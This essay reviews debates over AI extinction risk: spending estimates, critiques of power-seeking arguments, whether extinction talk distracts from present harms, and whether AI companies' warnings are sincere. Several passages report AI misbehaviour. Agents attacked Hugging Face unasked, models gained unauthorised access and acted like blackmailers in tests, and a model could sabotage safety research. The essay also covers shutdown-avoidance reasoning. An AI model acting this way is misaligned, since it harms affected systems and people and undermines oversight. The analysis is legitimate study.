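Even counting only people alive today, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than die of all causes in a year. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts a monetary value on avoiding such a risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than US annual GDP per person.

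How much to spend also depends on whether the spending works. Jones assumes, cautiously, that spending 1% more would cut the risk by a hundredth of 1% of itself. He takes the risk to be 1% and the rest of a person's life to be worth 180 times what that person consumes in a year:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

This suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP a year. Most of his fuller calculations give at least 1%, with no value placed on future generations. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is very low and spending would do little to reduce it.

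These sums support spending on safety more clearly than they support waiting. In earlier work, Jones found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it also lowered death rates.

Putting extinction ahead of every other disaster is harder to justify without counting future people. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses nuclear war as its example. The post assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war over a century, and that such a war would kill five billion people but usually not end civilisation permanently. If $25 billion would cut that chance from 40% to 39.6%, saving a life would cost $1,250, less than with bednets. The $25 billion is a guess carried over from work on pandemics. But if only present people matter, a war that kills five billion is more than half as bad as extinction, and it may be much more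 likely.

### Doubts about the probabilities

The usual argument that AI might cause extinction relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals. But money would also serve many of Thorstad's goals, yet he would not rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe has to show that many systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this.

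One argument relies on mistakes in training. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Language models understand instructions far better than the simple game-playing programs in many examples of misplaced goals. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will act. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to, which is a reason to doubt that moral understanding is enough to prevent harm, though the attack was far less serious than an attempt to disempower humanity.

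Another argument rests on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, while a running agent can reach many. For most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, staying on is better than being switched off. Thorstad replies that training doesn't produce goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go there.

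Thorstad shows that these arguments are incomplete, but he does not show that the risk is low. He thinks such doubts make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes for longtermists. These doubts also affect calculations about delaying AI. Assuming AI would save everyone, if the whole risk from AI is below about 0.75%, no one-year delay can reduce it enough to benefit people alive now on balance, though a longtermist could still want to wait.

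Longtermist caution becomes hard to defend when it depends on tiny probabilities. The calculation in *Astronomical Waste* implies that cutting existential risk by one in a million would justify a delay of a thousand years. That cut would save, on average, 8,000 of the people alive today, while 60 million people whom AI might have saved would die in the first year of the delay. Nobody can tell whether a real policy raises or lowers the risk by one in a million, so a slight error could reverse the advice.

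Disagreement about AI risk seems to come more from beliefs about what will happen than from values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman podcast episodes released between 2018 and 2026. They compared optimists with pessimists about existential risk and looked for the claims underlying each disagreement. About 40% of these claims were about cause and effect, such as whether good AI systems could contain a bad one, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

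Guests on one podcast may not represent everyone. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so Koçak and colleagues had the language models infer them, and the models may have missed some or got them wrong. The study also covered disagreement about how dangerous AI is, not about how long to wait, and values can matter more for the second question. For example, two people might agree that the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's model, the one who counts only people alive now should launch at once, while the one who counts future generations should wait unless the delay itself creates greater dangers.

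## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A warning of extinction can do harm even if it is correct. Critics say that such warnings take attention, money and regulation away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. The claim came up again in September 2026, when television news covered the risk of extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Jacob Coxon against personal attacks, but thought that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made a bad situation worse. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggested that people who overstate what AI can do also do harm, by encouraging its use in war and health care before it is ready.

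Both articles are also weak evidence against the hypothesis, since they discuss present harms in response to talk of extinction. But a few opinion columns settle very little. The hypothesis could be true of lawmakers but not of newspaper readers, or vice versa, so each group needs its own test.

### Public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The two political scientists had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

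Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI is to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it (the capability scale, Study 1). Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately how probable each outcome is within ten years (the likelihood scale) and how significant it would be if it happened (the impact scale, Study 2). In June, 4,800 Americans used all three scales (Study 3).

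The table gives the change in ratings among people who had read the existential-risk headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | Studies 1 and 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.14 |
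| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by luck, so they corrected for the number of tests. Three results in the table remain significant after that correction: the two rises for existential risks on the five-point scale and the rise of 0.18 for present harms. People who read about extinction became more worried about it, and on most measures they worried at least as much as before about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Ball's complaint about public attention suggests they would have become less worried about these present harms.

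The only sign of a fall is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which just misses significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051). If it is real, headlines about extinction make present harms look smaller by comparison, as the critics fear. Study 3 instead found a change of +0.11, and the published P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, and participants in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind while those in Study 3 rated them all. The drop was probably due to chance, but British participants may have reacted differently.

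The impact ratings are also rather odd. People in Study 3 thought existential risks were much less likely than present harms, but rated the two about equally for impact. Taken literally, this means a catastrophe for all humanity would have about as much impact as biased decisions. People may have used the scale to express general concern, without comparing the size of the two outcomes.

These experiments measure how reading five headlines affects someone's opinions immediately afterward. They can't show the effect of months of such headlines, and they took place more than two years before the surge of 2026. They also add stories about extinction without removing any others, whereas a newspaper has only one front page. If an editor gives it to Coxon, readers may never see the report on a faulty hiring tool. A reader's level of worry also doesn't determine how a foundation divides its budget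 or which bill a committee hears first.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, responded to the results by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi measured, from the influence of rival campaign groups on policy, and thought that talk of extinction had not distracted from present harms in either case.

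### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) are themselves worried about extinction, and they want a public movement strong enough to bring about regulation. To find out which warnings about AI work, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

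Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of the population. Even among people aged 18 to 24, the group that liked it most, it came fourth out of six. Messages within a theme varied, and a single one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real greatly lowered the average for mental health.

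This method makes people choose between warnings, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales let them rate every danger as serious. When extinction was one of the options, people usually chose the other. If warnings do compete for people's concern, present harms seem to have the advantage. But respondents chose between messages on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

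Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction is a weak message: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three tendencies are well known from other fields, but the group concedes that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In several polls, about 60% of respondents said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but people did not rank that risk, or AI in general, among the most important problems.

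Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children. A scandal about chatbots and suicide could lead to independent audits, safety testing before release and liability rules, which governments could later apply to catastrophic risks. In this plan, concern about present harms helps get extinction risk onto the agenda. They worry that the movement might stall at "shallow" measures such as age limits on chatbots. A parent or an AI ethics researcher might well consider an effective age limit a success in itself.

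### News coverage

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined which AI dangers the press reports. They collected English-language articles published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. The period includes the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. They used a language model to identify 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. One article could fall into several categories.

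In the United States, 37.3% of these articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, such as inequality, and 31.1% covered misuse by people, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2%, and misinformation in 19.5%. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which includes extinction caused by AI itself, appeared in 20.0%. It also includes ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, so the share for extinction must be smaller. Only Israel, at 21.4%, had a higher share in this category.

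Extinction did not dominate reporting on the dangers of AI over these three years, but it may still have displaced some coverage of other harms. Allaham and colleagues give only totals for the whole period, which can't show whether stories on discrimination fell when stories on extinction rose. Their sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls and ends almost two years before Coxon resigned.

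American right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control than left-wing outlets, whose stories on AI safety tended to be about unreliable products. Right-wing outlets also wrote more about discrimination, which appeared in 36.1% of their articles, against 24.9% on the left. This is partial evidence that the two subjects do not compete for space. But many of the right-wing articles on discrimination were complaints that AI was biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom the police arrested after a false face recognition match. A reader of the right-wing press could therefore see plenty about bias but little about the cases that worry AI ethics researchers. The comparison also rests on fewer than 500 right-wing articles.

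Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to find recurring themes in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, most of them from 2018 to 2023. Existential risk was a distinct theme, marked by words such as "destroy" and "wipe out". So were bias, hate speech, misinformation and the replacement of workers. These themes may have competed with one another, but their coexistence does not show that they did, and Anthis and colleagues did not try to measure cause and effect.

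They also interviewed 44 people who work with AI, some of them both before and after ChatGPT came out. When discussing the ethics of AI, the interviewees tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. They were therefore divided more between hope and worry than between present and future harms. One Indian data scientist combined environmental damage, the power of large companies and colonial history in a single argument, comparing AI to Britain's destruction of India's textile industry.

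Another participant, Sergio, said he switches off "completely" when he hears "catastrophic" or any other "big sounding words". Critics of extinction talk might find this reaction more useful to their case than the distraction hypothesis, because a listener who switches off might also ignore the next warning about AI, even one about a discriminatory hiring tool. Hoes and Gilardi's averages suggest the reaction is not common enough to lower concern overall, but some people may have reacted that way while others became more worried.

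### Researchers

Safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 major conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on one subject or the other. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together, leaving out those who appeared only once.

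Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. If people had chosen their partners at random, the figure would be about 50%, because the two camps are similar in size. 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

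The figure of 83.1% makes the field look more divided than it is, however. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with their own camp. For every collaboration across the divide, these percentages imply about 2.77 between safety researchers and 2.14 between ethics researchers:

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

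The numbers match exactly, which means that the calculation leaves out the mixed group, whose members have used the vocabulary of both camps. That group makes up 51% of the people on the map, all of whom publish repeatedly on these subjects, so the 83.1% describes only the other 49%.

Even a complete separation between AI safety and AI ethics research would not show that safety work had drawn anything away from ethics. Chemists and historians rarely write papers together, but that is not evidence that chemistry takes talent from history. Separation may even be slight evidence against diversion. If the two groups have different training and methods, fewer people could easily have joined either, and a new post in one is less likely to have taken a recruit from the other.

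Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers, so safety does not appear to have overwhelmed ethics. But two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics and only one in safety, and the count excluded papers that were only posted online, which is how safety researchers often share their work. The balance might look different with different sources. To detect diversion, researchers would have to follow individual authors over time and count how many moved from bias to existential risk after new funding arrived.

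### Money

The figure critics cite most readily is Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research. There is no obvious equivalent figure for AI ethics, because its funding is spread across university salaries, government grants and civil rights groups, and much of it is labelled as something else, such as law or sociology. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organisations continued to receive money while interest in existential risk rose. This is some evidence that their funding did not collapse, but they might have received more if donors had not become interested in existential risk.

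Both sums are tiny beside commercial investment. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022, according to the AI Index figures that Swoboda and colleagues quote. The whole $336 million is about 1.3% of that one year's investment. Even if research on bias received all of Open Philanthropy's safety budget, the companies whose products need checking would still heavily outspend the researchers. Roytburg and Miller note that both camps complain of too little investment.

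### What experts worry about

If existential risk had crowded out all other concerns among specialists, their priorities should show it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

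The experts varied widely in which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities were each picked by 21.6%. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice was only about twice as common as expected by chance. The top five include harms that have already begun, such as disinformation, and others that are mostly still to come.

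This spread could arise because each expert cares about both kinds of risk, or because two camps each chose the kind they care about. The overall percentages would be the same either way, so they don't show whether a typical expert is concerned about both.

The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe, which meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. That is far short of an existential catastrophe. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. With practical, affordable countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%:

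- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- centralisation of power (11%)

The estimate for AI that pursues the wrong aims, the danger at the centre of most arguments about extinction, fell to 9%. Experts who think in terms of catastrophe evidently have more than rogue machines in mind. The estimates deserve caution because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each estimated only the risks they knew about. The estimates also cover only five years, which leaves out much of what longtermists fear.

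Across nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave the developers of general-purpose models a responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and they rated governments and regulators about as high. They considered the public and other users the most vulnerable. Stories of rogue AI could lead a jury or a newspaper reader to excuse the developer, but these experts held developers responsible even when the danger came from the AI system itself.

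### Laws and lawsuits

Policymakers kept working on present harms as warnings of extinction first became prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 came five months after the Statement on AI Risk, and it dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job loss as well as more extreme dangers. Narayanan cites the order as a case where the safety and ethics camps benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

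In California in 2024, present harms crowded out catastrophic risks, if either crowded out the other. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, then vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, or more so.

Laws on present harms and laws on catastrophic risks both advanced in 2025. In May, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August, and state attorneys general took up the question of whether chatbots are safe for children. At the end of September, Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models. Two weeks later he signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide.

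This record makes it hard to argue that fear of extinction stopped legislators from acting on present harms. It is weaker evidence that the fear had no effect, because interest in all aspects of AI was growing, and legislators might have passed more laws on discrimination if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. The laws that passed also concern harms, such as deepfakes, that have sympathetic victims and few defenders. Employers who use unfair hiring software would oppose a law against it, so a legislature could neglect that kind of law while still passing laws on deepfakes.

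September 2026 is a harder test than 2023 because talk of extinction reached a far larger audience. It would be most useful to compare hearings and bills on hiring, policing and workers' rights from the months before and after. Lawsuits are less sensitive to distraction. Anyone who has suffered a harm can sue over it, and a court can't drop a copyright case because attention has shifted to rogue AI.

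### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
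- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

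The claim about politicians is the one that existing records test most directly, and the laws of 2023 to 2025 count against it.

Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the investment boom. They think ChatGPT explains it better, since a popular product attracted investors and also frightened people. That is probably right about most of the $25.2 billion, but "no evidence" goes too far. Fear of extinction helped bring about both OpenAI and Anthropic, which later received billions from investors. The surveys and article counts could not detect this kind of effect because it worked through a few dozen founders and donors.

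AI executives are prominent in policy debates. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the executives' wealth and power explain this better than their warnings of extinction do, and that tobacco and energy executives were just as prominent while playing down their products' dangers. They add that many academics and civil society figures also signed the Statement on AI Risk. A better test would be whether executives who warn of extinction get more meetings with ministers than equally rich executives who don't.

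Their evidence on how companies frame the discussion is the thinnest. They point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to an embarrassing failure, but it is little evidence of what the company usually chooses to talk about. Allaham and colleagues' counts don't fill this gap, because they measure what newspapers printed. Filling it would require counting how often each kind of risk appears in the companies' own speeches, blog posts and submissions to governments.

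These effects amount to distraction only if attention to one danger leaves less for another. Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that this doesn't happen in readers' minds. Swoboda and colleagues accept that practical work sometimes does involve such a trade-off. For example, a developer can remove biased and toxic text from a model's training data, but on some views of existential risk that would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If the same engineers could spend that time testing whether the model deceives its users, the company has to choose between the two tasks, however much its customers worry about both dangers.

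## Whether the warnings are sincere or serve as marketing

Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, which helps them attract customers and investors. Alexander (2026) summarizes the reasoning as the idea that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do a company's office work, but rejects the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

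Few industries could advertise this way. If an airline announced that its planes might crash, passengers would go elsewhere, because a safe arrival is what they are paying for. An AI that outwits all of humanity has, in a grim sense, performed very well. Investors also have little reason to mark a company down for the risk of extinction itself. Take a share that will be worth $100 if humanity survives. A 10% chance of extinction cuts its expected value to $90, but it cuts the value of every other share by a tenth too. (Lesser disasters are another matter, since the shareholders live to see the lawsuits.)

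The charge that the warnings are marketing combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the speakers don't believe their warnings, that they profit from them, and that they don't act like people who believe them. A vaccine maker profits from warnings about a disease whether or not they are true, and may believe them. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still behave recklessly.

### Deep hype

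*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such talk might attract money. In ordinary hype, a company promises major results soon, investors hurry in for fear of missing out, and within a few years everyone can see whether the product works. "Deep hype" is the promise to transform civilisation at some undefined future date. Almost nobody can check such a promise now, so the excitement can last much longer.

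"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition and could apply to almost any task, so its promoters can change what they are promising after a disappointment. A company whose promised new kind of insulin failed would struggle to recover. AGI's promoters fill the gaps in what anyone knows with scenarios and metaphors, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions". People take these more seriously than they would a novel because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists, whose business is betting on things that don't exist yet, then invest, which makes the story more believable to the next investor.

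Existential risk gives investment in AI a moral purpose. Investors who fund a company that promises to protect humanity can describe an extreme gamble as a duty, and themselves as the right people to steer the future. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this serves both longtermists and free-market libertarians, who come to treat democratic control as an obstacle.

This theoretical paper draws on what AI leaders have said and written. It describes how warnings could raise money but doesn't measure how much they did raise. Its account fits OpenAI's early years better than it fits 2026. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so its customers were paying for work its models could already do. The latest warnings also come with dates. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the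 internet within 6 to 12 months, which anyone can check by September 2027.

### Whether the speakers believe it

Alexander makes three arguments against the charge: experts with no stake in an AI company are just as worried as those with one, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be very stupid.

His best evidence about the leaders is a meeting on 27 October 2013, where Amodei discussed the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and two others. MIRI (2014) lists Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and links to a 62-page transcript. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so it is not a reliable record of anyone's exact words. But it came out nearly two years before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was, when Amodei had no AI to sell.

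In the transcript published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opens by saying that he, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. Amodei's dislike of "doomerism" in 2026 therefore also has a long history. A meeting about strategy doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was, but as a biophysicist he probably wouldn't have spent time on the question if he thought it was nonsense.

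By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, where he and Paul Christiano were the whole safety team. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped organisations working on AI could learn to cooperate on safety as more of them joined in. Alexander quotes a New Yorker report about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired that year to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Amodei proposed something close to this nine years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so he didn't invent the idea for Anthropic's investors.

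Hedley also recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the plan by repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is right, people at the same company who heard the same presentation about a catastrophe wanted quite different things. Asking whether "the companies" are sincere makes little sense, because it assumes that everyone in them has the same motive.

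The evidence on Altman is weaker. He called superhuman AI a grave threat in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, but within a few months he was proposing to build it, and he already ran a business that funded start-ups.

### What other researchers think

Researchers with nothing to sell share the fear, which suggests that it isn't only a sales pitch. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

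Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 2022 round, conducted before ChatGPT made AI companies famous, found nearly as much concern, with the median researcher putting the risk at 5%.

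Worried people may be more likely to answer a survey about AI's future. Grace and colleagues looked for this bias, and the survey's leader replied to critics of the method in an *FAQ* from AI Impacts. Even if the bias were large, there would still be many researchers who fear AI but do not sell it. The survey does not establish Alexander's claim that academics are *just as* concerned as company staff, because he gives no comparable figure for the staff. The answers are evidence of what researchers believe, and those beliefs may be wrong.

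Some people who profit from AI don't warn about it. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Andreessen invests in AI and Zuckerberg builds it, and both dismiss talk of doom. If warnings of extinction were an obvious way to sell AI, all three would have a financial reason to give them.

### Staff who gave up money

Some people have risked or given up money to give their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon gave up shares by resigning from Anthropic.

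Such a sacrifice is much better evidence of belief than a signature on an open letter, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose we start out evenly divided on whether someone believes the warnings. If 90% of believers would sign a letter but so would 60% of non-believers, who like the publicity, a signature raises the probability that this person is a believer from 50% to only 60%. If 20% of believers would give up a fortune to speak out, but only 2% of non-believers would, the probability after someone does so is

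(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

Kokotajlo's sacrifice is much stronger evidence of his own sincerity than of the sincerity of executives who stayed and kept their shares. Hubinger, who also stayed, insisted that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. An insincere employee could say that too, but would be less likely to add, as Hubinger did, that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, because customers and investors don't want to hear it.

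The evidence is strong that Amodei and many of the researchers are sincere about the danger. There is weaker evidence that they are sincere in believing the world is safer if they build the technology themselves. Amodei came to fear AI before he could make money from it, but he and his colleagues worked out the case for a frontier company of their own while they were starting one. People can honestly talk themselves into a convenient belief, so critics who suspect self-interest would do better to examine the argument for joining the race than the fear of extinction.

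### Whether the warnings pay

There seems to be no published study of how extinction warnings affect an AI company's sales or valuation. Researchers could test the effect on sales by showing two groups of business customers the same product, telling only one group that its makers fear it might end humanity, and comparing what each group would pay. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, they could also compare its share price with those of other technology companies in the hours after a prominent warning. The price change after a single warning would be weak evidence, because other news also moves prices.

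For now, the most useful document is the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, a description of its business that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization", as well as outside researchers and regulators, are concerned that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reprints the passage.

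Anthropic was more specific about the nearer dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work from inside. The company also wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

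Mills puts Anthropic's section on risks at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages on risks out of 335, compared with 38 pages for the rocket and AI company SpaceX.

This length is poor evidence of sincerity. A company may face shareholder lawsuits if it leaves out a risk that later comes true, but it seldom gets into trouble for listing too many. Lawyers would have advised Anthropic to mention extinction whatever its founders believed. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had anticipated the difficulty in September with a parody in which management calls the collapse of civilisation an acceptable cost of its noble mission and also mentions China.

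The tone of the prospectus is more informative. If fear helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasize it to prospective investors. But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

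Ortutay, by contrast, writes that AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". The founders' letter to shareholders gives this view some support. They write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which treats the danger as a sign of the power, as the critics say. They then present Anthropic as the company to trust with that power.

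The warnings can be both sincere and useful as marketing, because Anthropic is selling its caution more than fear of AI. A bank buying software to handle customer accounts will prefer a supplier known for worrying about safety, though it may not want to hear about human extinction. Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The article is a reprinted Reuters report based on a draft that Reuters reviewed about a month before publication.

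Public fear of AI can also cost AI companies money. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the document would describe public hostility to AI and datacentres as a key risk to the business. Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. Its legal form obliges it to weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against profit, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* pointed out in June that this might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

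A company could also profit if its warnings led to a slowdown. After Anthropic raised the idea in June, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead in selling AI to businesses. This is a stronger motive than the wish to sound powerful, because a leading company can gain from a freeze even if its warnings put customers off. But a freeze would also stop Anthropic from releasing new models, which it says bring in customers.

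### Effective altruists' stake in Anthropic

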